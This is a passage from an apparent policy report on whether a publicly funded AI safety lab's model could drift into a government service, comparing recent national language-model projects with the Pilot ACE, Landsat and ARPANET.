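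France shows how limits on deployment can weaken. According to Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* (2026), prime minister Sébastien Lecornu announced the Assistant's rollout four days after the American order and said France should not depend on partners able to cut off its access. The trial had begun six months earlier, so the cut-off cannot explain the project, but it gave ministers a very good argument for expanding it. Imperatrice (2026) reported in *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* that the state was forbidding officials to use tools such as ChatGPT and imposing a French model. The rule may be less strict in practice. That same month, DINUM (2026) told officials to prioritise the state's own tools, and 9,000 staff at the national pension fund had already been using Microsoft's Copilot Chat.

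In the official evaluation, 57% of testers said other AI systems met their needs better than the Assistant did, yet 56% said they now used foreign systems less at work. Under open competition, the first figure would suggest that the Assistant was likely to be discontinued, as Redbox was. But once a government restricts competitors for reasons of security or sovereignty, a weaker state tool can keep its users and may even gain a million more.

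Even so, this didn't lead France to train a state model. Stéphanie Schaer, DINUM's director, told a parliamentary inquiry in April 2026 that government policy now put existing products first and allowed custom development only as a last resort (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 25*, 2026). DINUM relies on two French companies, Mistral for models and Outscale for computing. When a government no longer trusts foreign suppliers, a domestic one can still keep it from turning to a state-built model. This protection is imperfect because Mistral's main investors are not European, as a French deputy pointed out in a written question to the Assemblée nationale.

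Britain has less to fall back on, because Cosine announced its planned frontier model only in June 2026. If a British safety lab had its own capable model, most officials would probably still use commercial products in ordinary times. But those products would do less to prevent a small service for documents that no outside supplier may see, or a specialised tool like those in DBT Assist. Little remained to restart after the Air Force closed NIPRGPT, but a lab that closed its pilot would still own the model and know how to run it, so the temptation to deploy it could return the next time a foreign supplier disappeared.

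## Have publicly funded research models turned into services?

Several public research bodies have trained or adapted their own models, unlike the teams behind NIPRGPT, Redbox and Albert, and some of those models now have users in government. Most of these cases are poor evidence of mission creep because government use was planned from the start. The closest match to a safety lab is a centre in Tokyo whose founders wanted to study how language models work and how far people can rely on them.

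### A centre that studies its own models

The National Institute of Informatics (NII) does computer science research and runs shared services for Japan's universities. In May 2023 it started LLM-jp, an open group of researchers and engineers who build language models. The group began with teams for data, model building and evaluation, and later added one for safety, according to its paper *LLM-jp* (2024).

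On 1 April 2024 NII opened a centre with its own staff and budget to take this work further. NII's *Research and Development Center for Large Language Models Established* (2024) lists the centre's three tasks: building models for research, making generative AI more transparent and reliable by working out why it behaves as it does, and improving the models, for example by adapting them to particular fields. The last task left some room for applied work.

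Japan's education and science ministry, MEXT, set the centre up as a research project. In a budget form, the *FY2023 Project Review Sheet* (2023), the ministry chose to judge the project by the size of its research model, the number of papers and conference talks, and the number of researchers and engineers who took part, but not by the number of users. The project ends in March 2029, at the end of fiscal year 2028.

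The ministry started it with ¥4.2 billion. With the later sums in MEXT's *Strengthening AI Development Capabilities* (2025), the total up to the draft budget for fiscal 2025 is about ¥9.9 billion, or roughly £50 million at an assumed ¥200 to the pound. About 85% of that came from supplementary budgets, which the government passes partway through a year, so the centre could not count on getting as much again.

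In December 2024 the centre released a model with 172 billion parameters, about the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020. Its next generation, LLM-jp-4, began with two smaller models in April 2026. One has 8.6 billion parameters, and the other has 32 billion but uses only 3.8 billion of them for each word fragment. The larger one scored 7.82 out of ten in a test of Japanese marked by another AI model, while GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, scored 7.29, according to NII's *Release of New Japanese LLMs*.

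A third model, with about 33 billion parameters, followed in the summer. Its training took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, estimated at six operations per parameter per token. This is a hundred times as much as one of Tice and colleagues' runs, but less than a quarter of the EU threshold for systemic risk. In July the centre began training a model with 305 billion parameters, which should be ready around March 2027.

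Sadao Kurohashi (2026), who directs both NII and the centre, describes the research in his *FY2025 Results Report* to the ministry. In one study, Inaba and colleagues examined the internals of five LLM-jp models of different sizes at 16 points during each model's training. The models learned English and Japanese separately at first and connected them later. The study required intermediate versions of each model, which companies rarely publish for their commercial models. The centre also writes safety data, including a set of dangerous or delicate questions with reference answers. It added 300 regionally sensitive questions to this set in July.

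Japan's AI Safety Institute partners with the centre but does not own it, and some people work for both. Satoshi Sekine (2025), who leads LLM-jp's safety group, listed both affiliations in *An All Japan/One Team Project for Generative AI Safety Benchmarks*, his invitation to other organisations to build shared safety tests.

### Who uses the Japanese models

The centre publishes its models under a licence that allows commercial use. By 1 July 2026 they had about 4.7 million downloads, but certainly far fewer users, because one program can download the same files repeatedly. Some companies have tried the models. In an April presentation, *Building a Knowledge Infrastructure*, Kurohashi (2026) mentioned Sakura Internet, which ran the smallest LLM-jp-4 model on its own chips, and GMO Connect, which reported 93% accuracy in extracting data from business documents with the 32-billion-parameter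 model.

The centre doesn't run the models for these companies. LLM-jp tells businesses on its release page to use them on their own responsibility. The centre counted 18 technical consultations between April 2024 and July 2026, fewer than one a month. The enquirers included the retailer Rakuten, a Red Cross hospital and the National Police Agency. Of the centre's 149 staff and associates, 60 are student research assistants, and the staff list has no category for user support. On this evidence, almost none of the centre's effort goes into serving users.

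Japan's Digital Agency runs an AI assistant called GENAI, with a pilot for 180,000 officials. In December 2025, the agency invited research institutes as well as companies to supply Japanese models for GENAI. According to its *Selection of Domestic LLMs for Government AI* (2026), suppliers had to offer their model free for a year, make it run on the government's cloud, and provide technical support and customisation. The agency also tested each model with 50 questions that the supplier had not seen, including one about a treaty that doesn't exist.

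The agency chose models from five private developers. The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* names NTT Data, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks among them. Between September and November, officials were to compare answers from these models and from those already in the assistant, without knowing which model had written each answer. The agency intends to start paying for the best models in fiscal 2027, partly to create steady demand for Japan's AI industry. A free model from a public institute would work against that aim, so Japanese industrial policy makes the research centre somewhat less likely to become the government's supplier.

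A public laboratory's work can still reach officials through a company. NICT, Japan's national communications research institute, built a model with 208 billion parameters and developed three smaller ones with Preferred Networks, according to NICT's *Building an LLM Faithful to Japanese Culture and Identity*. If Preferred Networks sold the government a model derived from those, the company would have to run the help desk, and NICT could continue its research.

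### Four exit strategies

The centre's plans have changed more than its daily work. Kurohashi's July report sets out four "exit strategies", a term that in Japanese research policy means plans for using results, not for closing down.

The most advanced project is a medical model built on LLM-jp. It has reached the pass mark of Japan's medical licensing examination, and its developers are now moving on to real clinical data. Another project, planned to run until fiscal 2028, will build AI agents for pupils, teachers and people who analyse teaching. A third team is studying how AI could help review grant applications by finding suitable reviewers, checking applications for inconsistencies and summarising comments.

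The fourth plan is much larger. NII is considering an AI service for the whole of Japanese academia, for tasks from organising laboratory notes to drafting papers. In April Kurohashi estimated that it would have about 1.43 million users: 500,000 researchers and support staff, 280,000 graduate students and 650,000 final-year undergraduates. The expected workload would take up the full capacity of 199 eight-chip servers. NII would need at least twice as many, or about 400, to give everybody an answer in reasonable time.

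That comes to 3,200 chips. From July 2026 the centre had about 940 recent chips for training its models, plus some older ones, so the service would need more than three times as many chips as the research. If NII and its partners bought the machines, the service would cost about ¥10.5 billion a year, more than MEXT gave the centre in total in the budgets described above. That is about ¥7,300 (£37) per user a year, close to the £40 for chips in the earlier licence calculation. A finance ministry might well like the price per person and overlook how small the research had become compared with the service.

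NII would offer several of the best open models on this service. It used its own 8.6-billion-parameter model mainly to estimate the cost. The centre's research model therefore helped start the plan, but the service may not depend on it.

The shift from the papers the ministry asked for in 2023 to plans for schools and hospitals three years later is not all mission creep. A separate public programme funds each of the medical, education and grant-review projects, so someone outside the centre approved them. The academic service is still a proposal, which Kurohashi presented publicly to a ministry working group. NII also has a better claim to such a service than most research bodies, because it already runs the universities' computer network and a search engine for academic papers. The service would stretch the centre's purpose but fit its parent institute's quite well, whereas AISI has no parent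 institute like this.

The research doesn't seem to have suffered so far. The centre published 27 papers in fiscal 2024, 52 in fiscal 2025 and 34 in less than four months of fiscal 2026. Paper counts are a crude measure, but they probably wouldn't have risen like this if the centre were shifting from research to running a service.

NII's plans for the end of the project are a better reason for concern. By March 2029 it wants to have both a leading centre for AI safety research and a base for running trustworthy AI in education, medicine and public administration. The same organisation might then supply a model to hospitals and investigate its faults. NII also says it will look for ways to fund the centre after the project ends. Sills's study of the polio foundation suggests that an organisation in this position will look for new work, and the centre has started looking nearly three years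 before the project ends. But NII may have included these plans simply because public funders like to hear how research will be useful.

### Models that were meant for users

The remaining Asian and European projects, apart from BLOOM, were intended for users from the beginning. The British model that the Turing Institute has proposed would be too.

Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council began TAIDE, the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine, in April 2023 to give Taiwan a model for traditional Chinese. The council adapted Meta's Llama 2, which avoided most of the computing cost of training a model from scratch. AI Taiwan's *Taiwan-developed generative AI system to expand applications* reports that the council released a 7-billion-parameter version for commercial use in April 2024, and that it also released a 13-billion-parameter version for research.

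The council's chairman, Wu Tsung-tsong, said the aim was a model on which companies and public bodies could build their own products, not a "Taiwanese version of ChatGPT" (Chuang and Chen, in *Taiwan develops AI model matching GPT 3.5, geared towards enterprise use*, give his reasons). Developers presented early uses in language teaching, farming advice and bank customer service, according to AI Taiwan's *Applications of Taiwan's new AI dialogue engine highlighted*. They had also trained the model for office work, including letters, summaries and translation.

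Taiwanese officials can now try TAIDE on a platform that the digital ministry, moda, runs for government agencies. The platform offers 32 models, including ChatGPT and Gemini, so that agencies can find out what they need before they buy. More than 30 agencies use it, but that figure covers all the models, and TAIDE's share could be tiny. The research council builds TAIDE while moda deals with the users, which is a sensible arrangement if the council wants to keep to research.

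The council's interest in TAIDE has gone up and down. In April 2026 it set up a task force for a new model that handles more than text. Chuang's *NSTC forms task force to lead Taiwan's multimodal AI foundation model development* describes this as a reversal of the council's earlier doubts about the project. A sponsor can evidently revive a state model that looks finished.

Switzerland's Apertus is more ambitious. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, using funding from the Swiss Confederation. In September 2025 they released versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, along with the training data and methods. They trained the larger version on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than half the EU threshold.

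The universities wanted others to turn Apertus into chatbots, translation systems and teaching tools, and Swisscom, the largest Swiss telecoms company, offered access to the model from the day of its launch (Swisscom, 2025). The Canton of Ticino has since built its own translation system on Apertus so that officials can translate sensitive documents without sending them elsewhere (EPFL, *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*). In an interview with the IT company ti&m, a member of the project said that Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court was running a pilot, and acknowledged that nobody can fully track who uses an open model.

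The universities released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. According to CSCS (2026), the supercomputing centre, they plan regular updates for research, education, public administration and industry as part of a "sovereign AI infrastructure". This promise creates an obligation even though the universities don't run the services. A canton that has built its translation system on Apertus will want the next version to arrive on time and work in much the same way.

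The Dutch organised GPT-NL almost like a product. TNO, an applied research organisation, began it in late 2023 with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, the universities' IT cooperative. The economics ministry gave €13.5 million. TNO's *The Netherlands starts realisation GPT-NL, its own open AI-language model* (2023) already divided the project into a development phase and an "exploitation" phase, and named government among the intended users.

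The team used only data it could lawfully use, including 25 years of Dutch newspaper articles that publishers agreed to supply. It trained the model on 88 H100 chips, making three passes through about 540 billion tokens at roughly six weeks a pass, according to GPT-NL (2026). That is about 290,000 chip-hours, which at £2 an hour would cost less than £600,000, about a twentieth of the grant. Most of the money was available for data, staff and other work before and after training.

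GPT-NL reached its first test partners as a beta version in February 2026. One test involves Gem, a virtual assistant that answers residents' questions for Dutch municipalities. According to HSD Foundation's *GPT-NL* (2026), ICTU, a public IT organisation, installed the model on its own machines for this test and is testing it with TNO and 27 municipalities. The interior ministry took the lead in the next phase that spring. The national library has also been testing the model, and the team expected to release a public version at the end of the year, according to CENL's *KB becomes launching partner of GPT-NL*.

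IO+'s *GPT-NL opens up* explains that professional users will pay a licence fee, part of which will go to the organisations that supplied data. This gives the newspapers a financial interest in the model's success, so both users and suppliers have a stake in GPT-NL before its public launch. In September 2026 TNO published a study, which the interior ministry had commissioned, of how the Dutch government could use open and European models (Digital Government lists both the study and the GPT-NL trials). This put TNO in the slightly awkward position of advising a possible customer about a market in which it had a product.

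Abu Dhabi went furthest in separating research from sales. Its Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre, opened its Falcon 40B model for research and commercial use in May 2023. The model had 40 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, and a state investment company offered to back promising uses of it, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi makes its Falcon 40B AI model open source* (2023). A version with 180 billion parameters followed later that year.

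The emirate's government then created a company, AI71, to build products on Falcon for businesses and public bodies. Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi launches new global AI company* describes plans to let customers run models on their own machines and so keep control of their data. DGE, the department responsible for TAMM, the platform Abu Dhabi's residents use to deal with their government, announced that TAMM would adopt Falcon too, but the announcement doesn't show how much TAMM went on to use it. By 2025 TII was building the models, AI71 was selling products and Amazon was helping to distribute them (Amazon, 2025).

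A separate company, AI71, took over TII's customers, but TII has kept training models. Its January 2026 releases included one with 7 billion parameters, much smaller than its 2023 flagship. TII also researches AI safety and evaluation, so it still both builds and evaluates AI.

### BLOOM, which nobody turned into a service

BLOOM had the best chance of becoming a French state model by accident. BigScience, an international group of researchers, built it between May 2021 and May 2022. The French government, the company Hugging Face and the participants' own organisations funded the work, according to the model's documentation in *Stronger Together* (2023). The group trained the 176-billion-parameter model on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, using computing time granted by the state's supercomputing agency (*BLOOM*, 2022).

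France therefore had access to a large, open, multilingual model months before ChatGPT appeared. No ministry seems to have turned it into a permanent service, and when the state later built Albert, it chose newer open models.

BigScience was a temporary collaboration, and when it ended, no institution was left with a budget to protect or engineers to keep busy. The model was also awkward to run because, at two bytes per parameter, it takes up about 350 gigabytes and needs at least five chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Smaller models soon outperformed it on many tasks.

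Research models no longer have to be huge to be useful, which largely removes size as a barrier to offering them as services. NII's smallest LLM-jp-4 model takes up about 17 gigabytes, runs on a single chip and beats GPT-4o on the Japanese test. A safety lab therefore cannot rely on the cost of running its model to keep users away. AISI's published models had about as many parameters as NII's smallest, but NII used more than twenty times as much training text and then trained its model to follow instructions.

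### No clear case of drift

None of the six projects counts as mission creep. The Japanese centre comes closest, but public bodies approved its applied projects separately and its largest proposal has not gone ahead.

| How deployment came about | Model | Who runs it for users | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned from the start | TAIDE | Taiwan's digital ministry; companies | On a trial platform for agencies; new model planned |
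| Planned from the start | Apertus | Swisscom; Canton of Ticino | Version 1.5 out since July |
| Planned from the start | GPT-NL | ICTU and other test partners | Beta tests; public version expected at year's end |
| Planned from the start | Falcon | AI71 and other companies | Smaller models released in January |
| Added later by decision | LLM-jp | Companies that host their own copies | Medical and education projects under way; academic service proposed |
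| Drift without a decision | None | – | – |
| No state service | BLOOM | Anyone who downloads it | Files still available |

The result is less reassuring than it sounds, because four of the projects were meant for deployment and so could hardly have drifted into it. Only two, LLM-jp and BLOOM, began mainly as research. Even if half of all research models drifted into service, a sample of two would include no drift a quarter of the time. The Japanese centre is also less than three years old, so there has been little time for drift there.

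The evidence also comes mostly from the builders and their sponsors. They announce launches, partners and download counts, but they are unlikely to announce it if a few dozen officials kept their accounts after a trial. Any of these projects might therefore have drifted into providing a service on a small scale without a public record of it.

None of these was a frontier model. Falcon 180B was among the strongest open models of 2023, but commercial systems were better, and EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* quotes a member of the Apertus team saying that the team isn't trying to compete with them. Officials who wanted the best assistant had no reason to press a research institute for access. They would have a much better reason if a safety lab owned a model close to the best available, particularly during a cut-off.

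Openness is probably the most important difference. NII, the Swiss universities and BigScience published their models, so anyone could download the files and run a service. Ticino didn't need the universities to host its translations. A safety lab might be unable to publish its model, because it could contain weapons knowledge or deliberate flaws, or be capable enough to help criminals. If the lab kept the files secret, other departments could use the model only on machines that the lab controlled or had approved. Every request would then reach the lab's own engineers, so secrecy, though sensible for safety, would make it harder for them to avoid running a service.

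## What happened when older laboratories' experimental systems acquired users?

A lab that kept its model secret might be the only organization able to run it. Many older laboratories were likewise the only ones able to run their experimental machines, satellites or networks, because nobody could quickly copy them. Three such systems gained far more users than an experiment needs: an early computer at Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), NASA's Landsat satellites, and the ARPANET, the American military research network that preceded the internet.

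### The Pilot ACE

NPL, the laboratory responsible for Britain's measurement standards, opened a Mathematics Division in 1945 whose job included computing for other people from the start. The division had 40 staff, desk calculators and punched-card machines to serve industry, according to Communications of the ACM's *Alan Turing's Other Universal Machine*. In October that year the mathematician Alan Turing joined to design an electronic computer, the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE). NPL's director, Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, probably pictured one machine at NPL serving the whole country, according to Early British Computers' *The ACE, the 'British National Computer'*. This was about four years before NPL had a working computer.

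Turing's plan called for 200 mercury delay lines, tubes that stored data as pulses of sound. *An interview with James H. Wilkinson* (Nash, 2004) quotes Wilkinson, Turing's former assistant, who thought NPL had neither the facilities nor the experience for such a large machine. NPL instead first built a smaller version, the Pilot ACE, which ran its first program on 10 May 1950. Its 11 long delay lines held 352 numbers or instructions, compared with 6,400 in Turing's plan.

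The Pilot ACE was an experimental computer meant to teach its builders how to make such machines. Wilkinson (1953), in *The Pilot ACE*, says that nobody intended it for extensive calculation, and that its designers cared most about using as little equipment as possible. It did not have a fully automatic multiplier. But it solved several real problems, and the team realised that with some changes it could match any existing computer and run faster than most. They began the changes early in 1951, and the machine did not work properly again until November. After a month of continuous running, it moved from the Electronics Section, which had helped to build it, to the Mathematics Division, where it ran for 13 hours a day.

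The Pilot ACE had customers because there were so few other computers. Cambridge University's EDSAC had offered a regular service since early 1950, but mainly to the university's own researchers. The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, sent calculations to the Pilot ACE from the end of 1951 until May 1955, according to *Computing at RAE Farnborough 1948-1968*.

The Pilot ACE cost about £50,000 and had earned more than £240,000 by 1954, from work on subjects such as crystals, aircraft and bomb trajectories, according to a museum note on Google Arts & Culture. That is at least £80,000 a year, which looks high compared with NPL's later earnings. In 1955–56, with a newer computer, NPL earned only £17,700 from industry, universities and the Atomic Energy Authority, a junior minister told MPs (Hansard, 1957). The museum's total probably includes work for government departments,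 which the minister's figure seems to leave out.

A trial machine became a working one, which was function creep but hardly mission creep, since the Mathematics Division already had the job of computing for others.

It is harder to judge how much serving users set back NPL's research plan. The team spent most of 1951 improving the Pilot ACE, and NPL didn't finish the full ACE until 1958, by which time a new kind of memory had made it obsolete. But the project was already late when the first customers arrived. The Post Office, which Darwin had wanted to help build the machine, was too busy repairing the telephone system. NPL's own first attempt to build a pilot machine failed in 1947, and Turing left the same year. Once the Mathematics Division had the Pilot ACE, the electronics engineers were also freer to work on its successor.

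Heavy use of the machine even helped one line of research. Its routines for floating-point arithmetic, which handles very large and very small numbers, were unusually fast, so Wilkinson could study how rounding errors build up in long calculations before this was practical elsewhere. He told Nash he was sure this was why the study of such errors first made progress at NPL. He won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, in 1970.

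English Electric, an NPL contractor that made aeroplanes and electrical equipment, eased the shortage of computers by turning the Pilot ACE into a commercial product, the DEUCE. It began selling the DEUCE in 1955 and had delivered about 33 by 1960, according to the Computer Conservation Society (2012). The Royal Aircraft Establishment took two. NPL also had one and still served departments such as the Admiralty, but its revenue from industry, universities and the Atomic Energy Authority fell by 46% in a year, to £9,500. The MP who had asked about the revenue said that such machines should be kept constantly occupied. The minister agreed, and explained that former customers had bought their own computers. A safety lab with idle chips could also expect to be told to keep them busy.

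### Landsat

English Electric wanted to sell what NPL had built. NASA had much more trouble finding somebody to take over Landsat, a series of satellites that record images of the Earth's land surface.

In the late 1960s, with spending on the Moon programme about to fall, NASA's leaders wanted to show that space brought practical benefits. The Department of the Interior wanted a simple satellite for geology and mapping, and wanted it quickly. In September 1966 the interior secretary, Stewart Udall, announced that his department would launch its own satellite in 1969. The department had no means to do this, as Mack explains in *LANDSAT and the Rise of Earth Resources Monitoring*, but the press and Congress then pushed NASA to hurry.

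NASA added a scanner that Department of Agriculture scientists wanted, partly to gain a second department's support and so weaken Interior's influence. But NASA's leaders still considered research and development the agency's proper job. They wanted the users' political support without having to run a service for them.

The Bureau of the Budget, which reviewed spending requests for the president, feared that NASA would create "a de facto operational satellite" and call it an experiment. It refused to approve the project in 1967, lost on appeal, and in 1969 tried to cut the budget from $41.5 million to $10 million. It also objected because the people who ran secret spy satellites opposed a civilian one, and because the Moon landings and the Vietnam War were already expensive.

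The Bureau couldn't stop the satellite, so it limited the ground equipment. It repeatedly cut the money for distributing images, and in 1969 it refused to release funds that Congress had appropriated for processing them. NASA got just enough capacity for a few scientific studies.

Landsat 1 launched on 23 July 1972 and attracted users despite its budget limits. By the end of 1974 it had sent back more than 100,000 images, and over 300 researchers had received data, according to NASA's *The Landsat Program and Landsat Science*. The limits left users with a slow service and outdated equipment that NASA could not replace until 1980. They also created a deadlock, because agencies hesitated to invest in using an experiment that might end, while the budget office would not approve a permanent system until wide use had proved its value.

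Users who relied on Landsat needed each new satellite to arrive before the old one failed and to produce images comparable with earlier ones, because much of their work involved looking for changes in crops, forests or cities. When NASA planned to put only a new sensor on the fourth satellite, users protested that they needed the old sensor as well. Landsat 4, launched in 1982, carried both. Mack concludes that operational needs displaced innovation because NASA had no separate experimental programme.

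President Carter chose the weather agency, NOAA, as Landsat's new operator. Interior was an obvious candidate, but other departments feared that it would neglect their needs. In a directive of 16 November 1979, described in a U.S. Senate hearing, Carter told NOAA to use Landsat's technology to keep the data continuous. He also set private operation as the eventual goal.

President Reagan moved faster toward that goal, and in 1983 proposed to transfer both Landsat and the weather satellites to private industry. Congress refused to give up the weather satellites, but in 1984 it passed a law to transfer Landsat. The winning bidder was EOSAT, a joint venture of Hughes and RCA. It received only a small subsidy, and the government did not promise to buy any images. By 1985 a NOAA official who supported Landsat had concluded that the market could not cover even the operating costs.

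Prices rose steeply, first under NOAA and then under EOSAT. A scene on computer tape cost roughly $200 in the 1970s. By the early 1990s, EOSAT charged over $4,000 for a much more detailed scene from the newer sensor, which many researchers could not afford. The company had little to invest in better satellites, and from 1986 it also had to compete with a French satellite, SPOT, that took sharper images.

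In 1992 Congress ended the arrangement and made NASA and the Defense Department responsible for Landsat. The Defense Department had used Landsat images in the Gulf War, but it withdrew in 1994 after a dispute over funding. That left NASA solely in charge of a system it had launched as an experiment 22 years earlier. EOSAT's successor kept Landsats 4 and 5 until 1 July 2001. According to Northern Virginia Community College, the government sold images from the newer Landsat 7 for the cost of filling an order, far below commercial prices. From 2008 it gave them away.

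Landsat had enough users to make closing it difficult, even though what they paid did not cover the cost of running it. NASA's attempt to hand the program to other operators failed mainly because each new operator became responsible for serving those users without secure funding.

### How ARPA gave up its network

The ARPANET began in 1969 as an experiment by ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It linked computers at ARPA-funded research centres and tested packet switching, which splits each message into small blocks and sends them separately. ARPA's contractors paid nothing for the service. The network grew from four nodes, or switching points, in December 1969 to 46 in June 1974. In the last 27 months of that period, the number of nodes at universities rose from 10 to 14, and those at government agencies from 5 to 20.

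ARPA had wanted researchers to share one another's computers, but many took more eagerly to electronic mail. In *A History of the ARPANET* (1981), Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), the company that built the switching machines and maintained the network, described mail's popularity as the programme's biggest surprise. BBN also found that users usually blamed the network when anything failed, even if the fault lay in a terminal, a modem or the distant computer. At Ames, a NASA research centre, the network's staff had to lead a massive search for a fault that turned out to be in the local telephone system.

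Keeping the service reliable also got in the way of experiments. *ARPANET Management Study* (Baran, Caulkins and colleagues, 1974) reports that BBN found serious problems with flow control, the mechanism that limits how fast computers send data. Its engineers had a new version ready by mid-1972. It worked on a laboratory network of three or four nodes but failed badly on the real one. Because people were using the network, the engineers could try again only on Tuesday mornings, and they needed about two and a half months to make the new version stable.

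ARPA was already trying to give up the network. According to History of Computer Communications' *Networking*, Larry Roberts, who ran the office responsible, realised in 1971 that the agency had no legal authority to operate a communications network. In March 1972 a Defense Department directive limited ARPA to research and development. The network accounted for at most 1.5% of the agency's budget, so losing it would not make ARPA much smaller. Outsiders kept asking to join, and Roberts's small staff spent much of their time allocating computing resources among the sites. Much as Wilson would expect, ARPA's managers wanted to be rid of a task that brought them little money and a great deal of administration.

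ARPA needed four years to find an operator for the ARPANET. *History of Computer Communications* reports that Roberts approached the telephone company AT&T, which turned him down. But Cerf (2019) recalls in *New journal article on IMPs, modems and gateways* that, as far as he knew, ARPA had only invited AT&T to take part, and AT&T declined. BBN showed little interest until three of its employees left to start a network company. BBN then recruited Roberts to run its subsidiary Telenet, which sold a similar service to the public but did not take over the ARPANET.

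Baran and colleagues, including Cerf, recommended that ARPA keep a small part of the network for experiments and gradually hand the rest to a consortium of suppliers and users. Cerf says ARPA declined. On 1 July 1975 the Defense Communications Agency, which ran the military's communications, took over the whole network, and ARPA helped for the first six months. According to Bolt Beranek and Newman, the new operator was to run the network for three years, or longer if no military network could yet provide an equivalent service.

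The service was no longer free. The Defense Communications Agency's *ARPANET Management Transition* (1975) set a charge of $4,900 a month for each node, plus 1% for overheads. If all 57 nodes paid, the total would be about $3.4 million a year, nearly as much as ARPA had spent on switching machines in the network's first four years. The agency also restricted the network to official business. It would connect an organization outside government only if a government sponsor applied on its behalf and no adequate commercial service existed.

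ARPA drifted somewhat by letting an experiment become a standing service, but its managers recognised the problem early and kept looking for a way out. After 1975, ARPA was one of the network's paying customers. Researchers continued to develop better routing and congestion control for the network, and their work still conflicted with ordinary traffic. In 1983 the Pentagon moved most military users to a separate network, a split similar to one Baran and colleagues had proposed nine years earlier.

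### Scarcity, dependence and a willing operator

The cases people remember as drift are a biased sample of experimental systems. Historians write about experiments that many people came to rely on, or about famous ones such as the Space Shuttle, which NASA declared operational after four flights. They have less reason to write about NASA's Orbiting Geophysical Observatory satellites, whose engineers finished their work and often moved to Landsat. Suppose 5 out of 100 experimental systems become services, and historians describe all 5 but only 5 of the other 95. Half of the recorded cases would then show drift, ten times the true rate. The Pilot ACE, Landsat and the ARPANET are therefore evidence of what happens after users arrive, but not of how often they arrive.

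All three systems offered something hard to get elsewhere. They differed more in how closely users were tied to them and in who was ready to take over.

| System | Alternatives for users | What tied users to it | Who took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot ACE | Very few until the DEUCE went on sale in 1955 | Little, because the DEUCE was a close copy | NPL's own Mathematics Division; then customers with their own DEUCEs |
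| Landsat | No comparable civilian satellite until SPOT in 1986 | The need for images comparable with earlier ones | NOAA, then EOSAT, neither with enough money |
| ARPANET | Few until commercial networks opened in the mid-1970s | Mail, and software on many connected computers | Defense Communications Agency, with charges to users |

Scarcity explains why the users came, and the operator's finances largely explain how each system ended. English Electric could sell computers at a profit, and the Defense Communications Agency could bill other parts of government. EOSAT had too few customers and no guaranteed sales, so responsibility for Landsat eventually returned to NASA. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and Landsat was also harder to hand over because satellites are expensive to replace.

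A safety lab's AI model would usually not be scarce. The Pilot ACE was faster than most computers of its time, but the lab's model would probably be slower or less capable than products any department could buy. Even for secret files, a government digital team could install a good open model on its own machines. The lab's model would be scarce mainly if access to commercial products were cut off, or if officials distrusted the available open models. NPL's lost revenue suggests that users might leave quickly once the shortage ended, unless somebody had a reason to keep the service running in case of another.

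Dependence would vary with the kind of use. An official who asks a chatbot to shorten a letter can switch to another one in a day. A department that has built the model into its software is more like a Landsat user, because it has tested its procedures against that model's behavior and a replacement could disrupt them. A lab could find a few dozen such connections harder to end than thousands of personal accounts.

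An AI model is easy to copy, which removes much of the conflict that troubled the older laboratories. BBN's engineers had only one full-sized network, so they had to wait for Tuesday mornings, while a safety lab's researchers could damage one copy of their model as officials used another. Copying also makes a hand-off much faster. NPL's customers waited five years between the Pilot ACE's first program and the first DEUCE, but a lab could send its model's files to another department in an afternoon. The recipient would still need chips, engineers and permission to hold the files. Landsat showed that a body may be unable to run a service even when a president or minister has assigned it the job.

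An AI model becomes outdated much faster than these older systems. The Pilot ACE was still doing paid work after three years, and in 1974 the ARPANET ran on computers with ten-year-old technology. A lab's model might have few willing users within two years of launch. A single model is therefore less likely to become a permanent service, and many experimental services might end because nobody updates them.

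Users who stayed, however, would ask for a newer model, and they would mean something different by continuity than Landsat's users did. They would want the new model to be much better but still work with their prompts and software. Whenever the lab planned a large training run, it could then face the choice NASA faced with the fourth Landsat satellite, between trying something new and keeping what users relied on.

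Rapid ageing also limits what a hand-off can achieve. If a lab takes as long as ARPA did to find an operator, the model will be obsolete before the transfer. If it sends the files at once, the operator will need a successor within a year or two. English Electric avoided this problem by learning to design computers itself, and it followed the DEUCE with its own machine, the KDF9. An operator that can neither train nor buy its next model will come back to the lab for one, so the lab will remain its supplier.

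## Would serving users harm a lab's safety work or improve it?

A lab that supplies a working model has to fit some of its research around users' needs, which could harm its safety work. Support could take up staff and chips, release dates could cut testing short, the lab could judge its own model too leniently, and AI companies could stop sharing unreleased models with a competitor. But some people argue that a public lab should want users because real use exposes faults that tests miss, voters can hold the owners of a public model to account, and good researchers want to work on leading systems.

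### What support takes from research

More money would solve part of the support problem. The 500,000-account service in the earlier licence calculation would keep about 1,140 chips busy, enough for 500 training runs a year like those of Tice and colleagues. Research would lose a great deal if the lab had to run the service on chips it already owned, but nothing if the Treasury paid for extra chips.

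Skilled people are harder to get. The same service would need 150 support staff, which would double the size of a lab with 150 researchers. New recruits can answer most emails, but when the model gives a department a strange answer, the people who trained it may be the only ones who can explain why.

NASA's experience with the Space Shuttle shows how small requests can use up experts' time. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that when one customer asked to move a satellite launch from December 1985 to March 1986, NASA had to rearrange the cargo of four flights. NASA usually agreed to such requests and never charged the penalties it could have. A change five months before launch could raise the resources a flight needed by about 30%, and more than a fifth of major changes came later than that. Harold Draughon, who managed the office that fitted these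 plans together, spent over half his time on unimportant late additions, and told investigators he was working on chicken eggs instead of rocket stages.

A lab can limit this harm by capping the number of accounts and refusing special requests. The Japanese centre that builds LLM-jp avoids nearly all of it by publishing its models and leaving companies to run them. A lab with a secret model couldn't publish it. NASA's record also suggests that refusing customers is harder than it sounds.

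### The Shuttle's timetable

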